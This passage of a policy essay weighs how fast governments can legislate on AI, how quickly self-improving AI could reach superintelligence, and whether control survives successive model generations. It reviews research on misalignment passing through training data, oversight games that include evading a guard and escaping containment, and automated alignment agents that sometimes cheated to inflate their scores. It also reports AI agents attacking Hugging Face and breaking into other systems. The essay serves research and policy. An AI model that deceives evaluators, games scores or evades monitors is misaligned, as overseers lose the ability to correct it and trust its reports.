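Wiblin sees four ways around the veto. Congress could pass measures that both parties like, such as better security for model weights. It could attach others to bills that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could hold up nominees whose views on AI they reject. And either chamber could hold hearings and make company staff answer questions under oath. Hearings would be the quickest, and could reveal which models companies are training and whether they have kept any safety tests secret. None of the four would stop a training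 run unless Congress put the power to do so into a bill the president was willing to sign.

Some people think even a quick statute would be too late. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones describes this as an outlier view even among people who worry about extreme risks.

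A disaster could also make Congress act much faster. Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which Biden later used for his reporting rules, less than eleven weeks after the Korean War began. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by only about half in that time. Wiblin thinks another incident as shocking as the Hugging Face attack might be enough to overcome the veto. But he expects that legislators would by then know less about the subject on average and might want to punish AI companies for its own sake, so he advises people to draft good bills now.

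### Making law faster

Legislatures can write the purpose of a law into the statute and let an agency fill in the details. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. It can also apply the strictest duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. California's more cautious law, SB 53, requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

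American agencies are not always faster than legislatures. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the 16 federal rules it studied had taken about four years on average to complete. Agencies also have less room to reinterpret old laws. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency that stretched an old statute to cover a new kind of AI could easily lose in court. For agencies to keep pace with AI, Congress would have to clearly delegate the power to regulate it and exempt urgent rules from the ordinary procedure.

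A law could also base duties on measured capability, so that it would apply to stronger models without amendment. METR's difficulties in measuring capability suggest that such a law would be hard to apply. If it covered every model with a horizon above 24 hours, Anthropic could claim that Opus 4.6 was exempt because METR's estimate was 12 hours, while a regulator could point to the top of the interval, 66 hours. A change in the test could also push an unchanged model over the threshold, as METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent when METR changed its tasks. A legislature could reduce these problems by letting a rough measurement trigger an investigation and leaving any ban to officials who had examined the model.

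Such a law would also need data that only the companies have. OpenAI has proposed requiring laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up the development of its own successors. If that were a legal duty, a regulator could at least demand the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

The best way for governments to act quickly is to create legal powers before they need them. The directive against Fable 5 took effect within a day because the Commerce Department already had the export powers it used. Congress could similarly authorise a regulator to halt a training run for a month if specified tests found a severe danger, and let the company appeal to a court in the meantime. Even if that law took two years to pass, officials could then use it within hours.

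Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so high that governments should spend money on experts and secure testing even if there is a 95 per cent chance it will be wasted. This is convincing for salaries and laboratories, but less so for the power to halt a company's work, because an official who misuses that power does more harm than an expert who sits idle. The conditions for using the power therefore matter as much as having it.

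Sunset clauses deal with the opposite danger, that a bad rule lasts too long. A law with such a clause expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. But useful laws can expire too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that give the government information about hacking, lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a fight over the federal budget. Congress restored it about six weeks later. If a law on reporting AI incidents lapsed in the same way, companies could stop reporting them just as a new generation of models came out.

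### The case for waiting

Dean Ball thinks legislators are in more danger of acting too early than too late, even though he told Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence was 80 to 90 per cent likely within 20 years. He argues that "regulation invites path dependency", since agencies, companies and lawyers adapt to the first set of rules and then resist changing it. A government that regulated now might focus on rogue AI when the companies' power was the greater danger, or restrict open-weight models and later find that they had been a useful check on that power.

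Ball thinks governments can take small steps now but should leave the ambitious ones until they understand the technology and its economics better. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, partly because the new reasoning models had impressed him between the two bills. He also thinks a democratic government is supposed to react to what people want, and that people ask too much when they expect it to act first.

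In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with Max Tegmark, Ball objected more specifically that a ban would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover systems that people want, such as one that solved the great open problems of mathematics. Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. He replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. He said legislators could instead list the harms they will not accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons, and require each company to show that its system will not cause them.

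Tegmark's approach would age better than a definition, because the list of harms would change much more slowly than the models. But Ball pointed out that nobody can prove a negative, and that regulators check aircraft engines and other parts against technical standards rather than asking manufacturers to prove that their planes will never crash. AI has few such standards, so a strict regulator would have to reject every powerful system or accept evidence that nobody knows how to judge. Tegmark might be content with the first result, but his safety standard would then amount to the ban that Ball objects to.

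Ball's warning about path dependency applies most strongly to laws that create a large licensing agency or prescribe a technical method. It applies less to duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which a legislature can repeal without dismantling much. The EU's delay also suggests that rules are not so hard to loosen when industry wants it. Waiting to legislate creates path dependency too, because companies build data centres, customers come to rely on their models, and investors gain a large stake in preventing any interruption. This is how Collingridge expected a technology to become hard to control.

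## How long might the step from advanced AI to superintelligence take?

A state that controls advanced AI can use that control to shape a superintelligence only while somebody is still building it. It loses the first part of that time while officials learn that the transition has begun, decide what to do and wait for their orders to take effect. News of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal took 84 days to reach the agency concerned. If AI went from matching the best human researchers to far exceeding them in two months, a government that heard about it 84 days after it began would be too late to shape the result. The same delay would hardly matter if the transition took 20 years.

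### Where the idea of a sudden transition comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". But his argument does not establish how fast this would happen or account for the possibility that each improvement is much harder to find than the last. A machine twice as good at research might then need longer for its next improvement than it did for the previous one.

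In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He expected machines that think much faster than people to bring an equally large change. He thought this new era might begin within a month or two of the first breakthrough, or even a day or two, and said he would be surprised if the breakthrough came before 2005 or after 2030.

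Vinge also argued that governments could not prevent this, even if all of them understood the danger and were "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Because this argument is based on competition between rivals, it would apply to a slow transition too. He did accept that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

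Smith expects the step to take only months, but his Mises Wire article relies on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose timetable is much slower. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period of technological change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045, which would give a government 16 years between the two.

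### The arithmetic of a software explosion

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research and improved only software, without any additional chips. Whether progress would then speed up or slow down depends on a quantity researchers can measure, called r, which is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

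Suppose that twice as capable software does twice as much research on the same chips. To double capability once more, researchers have to multiply all the effort made so far by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI doing the work is now twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If it is below 1, they get longer, even though AI does all the research. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

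| r | Second doubling | Five doublings (32 times) | Ten doublings (1,024 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 months | 11 months | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 10 years | 341 years |

With r = 2, the doublings take 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 months and so on, and an infinite series of them would take 13.7 months in total. With r = 1.2, the total would be about 37 months. In practice, the doublings could not keep accelerating indefinitely. The twentieth doubling at r = 2 would take about four hours, far less than it takes to train a model. A fixed stock of chips also limits what even the best software can do, and r would fall as researchers approached that limit. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) therefore considers the distance to the limits of software separately,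 along with the diminishing returns from having more researchers work in parallel.

Nobody knows how many doublings separate advanced AI from superintelligence. If five were enough, the interval would be between 11 and 20 months for any r from 1 to 2, so r would matter less. Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past software progress is compatible with r above 1, so a runaway is possible once AI has automated the research. They don't claim that one has begun.

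### What could slow it down

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, which takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If a company had ten times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a tenth as many chips for experiments. Economists have tried to measure how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

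Training a new model from scratch also takes months. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around both problems. Better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less computing power in the past, so each round of progress could shorten the next. This is plausible for small improvements, but if the important discoveries show up only in very large runs, developers would still have to wait for those runs to finish.

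Superintelligence also has to exceed people in fields where experiments happen outside a computer. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes that long even if an AI designed the drug. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think runaway improvement in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. AI might then become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it does at medicine or running a factory.

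Finally, ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of what a chip can do, better use of the chip can at most double the program's efficiency. If a developer's costs are split equally between two processes and AI improves only one of them, the total can fall by at most half. Progress might therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

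People also slow the work at Anthropic. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October 2026 study in which Anthropic found that its AI agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would take about a fifth as long. Unlike the chip shortage, this delay will last only as long as the company wants people to approve the work.

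### What companies measured in 2026

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls AI "leading", a model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where people and AI at least collaborate, but none was at AL5.

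The index measures the division of labour, and a laboratory can hand over a lot of work without getting much faster. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe that the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had inferred a larger effect from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were merging, which was eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. Under every economic model he tried, this implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him. Both claims could be true, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments.

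In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and thought that growth in computing power did not explain it. In informal polls, some employees believed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which suggests that employees' impressions are a poor guide to how fast a whole laboratory is progressing.

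METR warns that its index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show a runaway, in which a laboratory would keep getting faster. A laboratory that became twice as fast and stayed at that speed would halve the time to superintelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for that. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, and estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that the return to research, which corresponds to r, is about 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. For progress to sustain itself without more chips or staff, the extra 4.5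 points must therefore at least double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

They estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent a point. Engineers surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic had in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. A gain of 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last if the numbers of chips and staff stopped growing. The true gain may be smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If AI had only doubled research effort, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point.

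However, the difference between 9 and 15 per cent is not very reassuring, because the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. With Epoch AI's best guess of ten, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, below their estimated gain of 9. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. They expect the gain per point to increase as models improve, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

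Critics doubt that AI can do enough of the research. Ramez Naam's comparison with real work inside AI companies found that models are reliable only on short tasks, and Gary Marcus objects that success on software tasks does not show general intelligence. Reliability matters a great deal when nobody checks the work. If a model gets each step of a ten-step project right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the project without a mistake about 11 per cent of the time.

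The best results also come from tasks with a clear answer. In one test, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But models failed when METR asked them to design useful new tests for AI. The critics have good evidence that AI cannot yet run a laboratory, but less evidence about how long that will last, given that Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months.

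Most forecasts are about when the transition might start, not how long it would last. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In September, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper in which more than 20 researchers wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

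### How long a government would have

The estimates have very different implications for a government. The figures for r below assume that software improves a thousandfold and that the first doubling takes four months.

| View | Interval | What a government could use |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Days to a few months | Powers it already has, if it notices in time |
| Smith | Months | Existing powers, perhaps an emergency law |
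| r = 2 | 13 months | A law as quick as California's SB 53, with a month to spare |
| r = 1.2 | 25 months | A bill that takes one two-year Congress, if work starts at once |
| Kurzweil | 16 years | Several laws, with time to correct mistakes |
| r = 0.5 | Centuries | Ordinary legislation |

If Naam and Marcus are right, a government also has time to pass ordinary legislation, though neither has given a figure that could be included in the table.

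The shorter intervals would give governments less time to respond than their length suggests, because growth would speed up. If r = 2, capability would grow 32-fold in the first 11 months and another 32-fold in the next two. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence would have only weeks left to act. It also couldn't safely wait for a company to report that AI was doing all the research, because research could speed up substantially before then. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking this possibility.

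Noticing that research is speeding up will also get harder as AI does more of the work. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Automatic monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked over 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50. Anthropic may well be choosing the right 50, but an inspector would depend largely on other AI systems to find out whether the research was speeding up.

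### Can anyone lengthen the interval?

In the simple model, research speed is proportional to computing power, so halving the chips available for research would double every interval in the first table. Thirteen months would become 26, and 25 would become 50. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has described a similar future in which models fully improve themselves and the pace depends almost entirely on available computing power. A state that controlled the chips would then have more influence over the speed of progress than it would today, because progress now also depends on thousands of human researchers.

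Companies have already shown that they can pause some of their training. In *Path to Astra*, a September post, OpenAI described a two-week pause in training models for deployment after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also said that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

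These pauses were short and meant to fix security problems. A two-week pause is about a ninth of a four-month doubling time. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for "an extra year or two". That would make little difference on Kurzweil's timetable, but it would be a large gain if the transition took 13 or 25 months. Researchers could then use the extra time to study models much closer to superintelligence than today's.

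A one-year pause in training would delay progress by less than a year if developers kept buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power multiplies by about 3.3 each year, so developers could resume training with more than three times the computing power and make up part of the lost time. To get the full year's delay, a state would also have to limit the growth of computing power. Local opposition already limits it somewhat, though unintentionally. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

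Amodei asked for both government regulation and an industry slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Clark reports in his newsletter that 1,337 employees, including senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

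Some outsiders distrust the companies' motives. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down", according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that Anthropic proposed a way for laboratories in several countries to verify one another's pauses, because a single laboratory stopping would only change who was ahead. That condition is reasonable, but it also lets the company carry on until others agree. Governments would need to enforce the proposal whether or not it is sincere, and the American government has refused to slow development.

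For now, how long the step to superintelligence takes depends largely on decisions inside AI companies. Anthropic, for example, could speed up its research by letting AI agents approve more of their own work instead of waiting for a person, and no federal law would prevent it.

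## Does control of one generation of AI pass to the next?

When a company replaces a model with a more capable one, the government keeps its legal and physical control if the company trains the successor in the same data centres and under the same law. Control over how the model behaves is harder to keep, because it depends on the successor having the aims and habits its developer intended, and the developer can't be sure of that just because the previous model behaved well.

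Legal control carries over fairly easily because it applies to companies and buildings. When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on "future models" as well. A law like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover every successor automatically, since it applies to the developer. But a more efficient successor may fall below a compute threshold, researchers may leave to start a company that no rule covers yet, and someone may build the successor abroad. A legislature can close the first two gaps with ordinary legislation.

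A model's good behaviour doesn't automatically carry over to the next generation. Developers often train new weights for each generation and then have to train good behaviour into the model again. They can reuse the old training method, but nobody has tested it on capabilities the old model lacked. The new model's behaviour also increasingly depends on the old model, which helps to make it.

### How a model shapes its successor

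A model can write some of the text and worked solutions that its successor learns from. It can grade the successor's answers during training, which pushes the successor towards whatever the model rates highly. It can write the software that trains and tests the successor, where a mistake may change the result without leaving a trace in the training data. It can also do alignment research, devising and testing methods meant to make the successor behave as intended.

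A model might use this influence on purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question in which a model must choose between making its successor follow the official specification and secretly passing on its own values while making the successor look compliant to evaluators. A model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do in a real training run. But a model can also shape its successor without planning to.

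### Traits that pass through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, although the lists it was trained on contained only numbers.

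Cloud and colleagues also found that student models became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher model, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026).

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' shared starting point. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and someone then adjusts the teacher's weights slightly so that it prefers cats. The adjustment also slightly changes the numbers the teacher produces. Training the student on those numbers moves its weights in roughly the same direction, so it also comes to prefer cats. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between models that had started from different weights. If that were always true, traits would pass this way between versions built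 on the same base model, but not to a successor trained from scratch.

Later studies differ on how far the effect reaches. Nief and colleagues think it comes from LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the model receives before each conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none, against a baseline of 9 per cent.

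In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get a preference for a chosen animal to pass from a teacher model to a student model when they trained all the weights. It also passed, though much more weakly, between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of runs produced a student that favoured the chosen animal more than any student in a control group did. Among those runs, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent of runs passed that test, and the median gain was below one percentage point.

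Most of these experiments used harmless preferences and very small models, with 160 million parameters. They suggest that the effect is real but fragile, and strongest between closely related models. They do not show that a frontier model's faults will reliably reappear in its successor.

For a regulator, the more important result is that a misaligned teacher model can pass on its misalignment just by grading a student's answers. Askin and colleagues let the student write its own answers, while a misaligned teacher built from the same base model only supplied the probability it would have given to each word the student chose. The student became misaligned, and more so than when it imitated the teacher's own text. An inspector who read every word of the training text would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was in the model that scored it. Inspectors would therefore also need to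 know which models had written or graded the data, and how those models had behaved in tests.

Testing the successor for its predecessor's known faults may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that a teacher model's preference for one colour sometimes strengthened the student model's preference for a different colour more than its preference for the same one.

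Desirable traits can pass in the same way. When Askin and colleagues trained a misaligned student with an aligned teacher, the student became aligned again. This is good news for a developer whose current model behaves well, but a teacher can pass on only the habits it has, and a more capable successor will face situations the teacher never did.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

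People can still judge much of what today's models produce, but they could not reliably check a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman model. Researchers working on scalable oversight are looking for ways for weaker overseers, human or AI, to supervise a more capable system. If they succeed, each generation of AI could help people supervise the next.

The best-known early experiment is by a team at OpenAI that included Ilya Sutskever and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on the correct labels. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that weak supervision had recovered:

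(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the strong model trained on correct labels gets 90 per cent and the student gets 75 per cent, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the share is one half.

The students consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded it for confident answers, even where these contradicted its supervisor. The researchers think this works because a strong model can already do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task people want done.

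The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This is a serious weakness because developers use such predictions to train a model's conduct. Burns and colleagues also warned that their test might be too easy. GPT-4 had already seen human-level answers to these tasks in the human writing it was trained on, but nobody can show a superhuman model superhuman examples. GPT-4 may also have been bad at imitating a small model's particular errors, while a future model will know well what mistakes people make and could learn to repeat them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found in theory that a strong model trained for too long on weak labels starts to fit their errors.

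According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company has since built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on the problem Burns and colleagues posed.

### Oversight as a game

Burns and colleagues measured whether a strong model would learn from a weak supervisor, but their strong model was not trying to deceive anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper Max Tegmark co-wrote, considered what happens if it is. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent:

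- in Mafia, villagers discuss who among them is secretly a killer
- in Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right
- in Backdoor Code, the guard looks for a hidden flaw in a program
- in Wargames, the guard tries to keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story

Each model received ratings like those of chess players. If the opponent's rating in a game is d points higher than the guard's, the guard wins with probability

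1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equally rated players each win half of their games, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one in eleven. General ability had a separate rating, based on people's votes for chatbots' answers. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponents more than the guards, though mainly because more of the opponents' programs worked.

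Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a weak but trusted guard could supervise an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability. They put the chance of success at 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. Even the Debate figure is poor, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates allow for oversight in several steps, in which the guard supervises a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the guard for the next. A simplified example shows when this helps. Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead in general ability and each of those points adds one point in the game, but guards have a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent.

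| Steps | Lead in general ability at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps make each handover safer but require more handovers, and beyond four steps the extra chances of failure outweigh the benefit. If guards had no natural advantage, a single step would succeed about 1 per cent of the time and two steps slightly less often, so extra steps would not help.

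The estimates are rough because the models were playing assigned roles, and the researchers tested only single steps and calculated the rest. More importantly, the opponent in each game was trying to defeat its supervisor. A successor that mostly shared its developer's aims would be far easier to supervise. The low figures therefore show how little protection supervision might give once alignment has failed, but they don't measure how likely that failure is.

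### Letting AI do the alignment research

The most direct test of whether AI can help align its successors came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks.

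Five Claude agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on test questions the agents never saw. The program rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Monitors read the code before each run to check that the agent was not copying behaviour from a stronger model or using the test data.

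The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the researchers had kept back and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the people, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, whereas each person submitted an idea without seeing any results.

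In those experiments a strong model repaired weaker ones, but when one generation of AI aligns the next, the weaker model has to train the stronger one. So Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent.

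That is an impressive result for a weaker supervisor, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half the gain Cunningham and colleagues expect from one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

Another limit is that people chose the ten faults and how to measure them. An agent cannot improve a score that nobody has defined, and the most dangerous faults of a new generation may be ones earlier models were too weak to show. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training. They worry that alignment research will fall behind as models work for days at a time, because some faults will appear only in long, expensive experiments, while developers can still measure capability quickly.

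Monitors found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), usually by submitting the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. But the agents were not trying very hard to hide their cheating, so the monitors might do worse against agents that tried harder.

### The arithmetic of repeated handovers

If control of conduct survives each handover independently with the same probability p, the chance that it survives n handovers is p^n, which shrinks quickly unless p is very close to 1. Engels and colleagues use the same reasoning to define a half-life of control, the point at which the chance that control survives falls to one half.

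| Chance of surviving one handover | Chance of surviving ten | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 14 handovers |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 69 handovers |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 693 handovers |

A developer who was 95 per cent sure of controlling each new model would probably feel confident every time, but would still have a 40 per cent chance of losing control within ten generations. The calculation is a useful warning, but its assumptions are probably false.

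The outcomes of successive handovers are linked. A developer might use one alignment method throughout, with a 95 per cent chance that it works for every generation and a 5 per cent chance that it works for none. Each of ten handovers would then have a 95 per cent chance of success, but so would all ten together, and the first success would show that the method works for every generation. A method could also work up to a certain level of ability and then stop working, in which case nine successful handovers would be little evidence that the tenth will succeed.

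The calculation also treats every failure as final, although developers can correct mistakes. In September 2026, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its production models over time, and suspects that changes in training were responsible. If each well-behaved generation had a 5 per cent chance of being followed by a faulty one, and each faulty generation had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by a well-behaved one, about 91 per cent of generations would behave well in the long run. But developers can correct faults only while people can still notice them and retrain or switch off the faulty model.

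Slow changes are harder to notice than sudden ones. If each generation refuses 2 per cent fewer harmful requests than the last, the change between successive generations looks small, but the tenth successor refuses 18 per cent fewer than the original model did. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore measures how far a self-improving system has moved from the first model rather than from the previous one. A regulator could require developers to do the same by running a fixed set of tests on every generation, alongside any new ones.

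Handovers differ in size, and one large jump may matter more than many small ones. If nine handovers each have a 99 per cent chance of success and a tenth has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all ten succeed is about 46 per cent, and nearly all of the risk comes from the tenth. Nobody can say for certain what counts as a handover. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months, which might be two handovers or none. A government would do better to look for dangerous jumps than to count releases.

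One such jump would be a change in the process that produces successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that an AI system that can revise this process might also relax its standards for accepting new models. Any guarantee for the old process would then need checking again. Theorists have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor it cannot fully simulate, a problem they call Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. The results so far hold for idealised agents under particular conditions, and it is an open question whether anything similar holds for language models over many updates.

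### Why gradual succession might preserve control

The optimistic argument depends on each model being only slightly more capable than the last. The people and AI systems that understood the old model can then probably understand most of the new one. They can compare the two on the same tasks and have the old model monitor the new one's work. Aligned teacher models can pass on good behaviors as well as bad ones, and the experiment with Sonnet 5 suggests that a weaker model can do much of the alignment work on a slightly stronger one.

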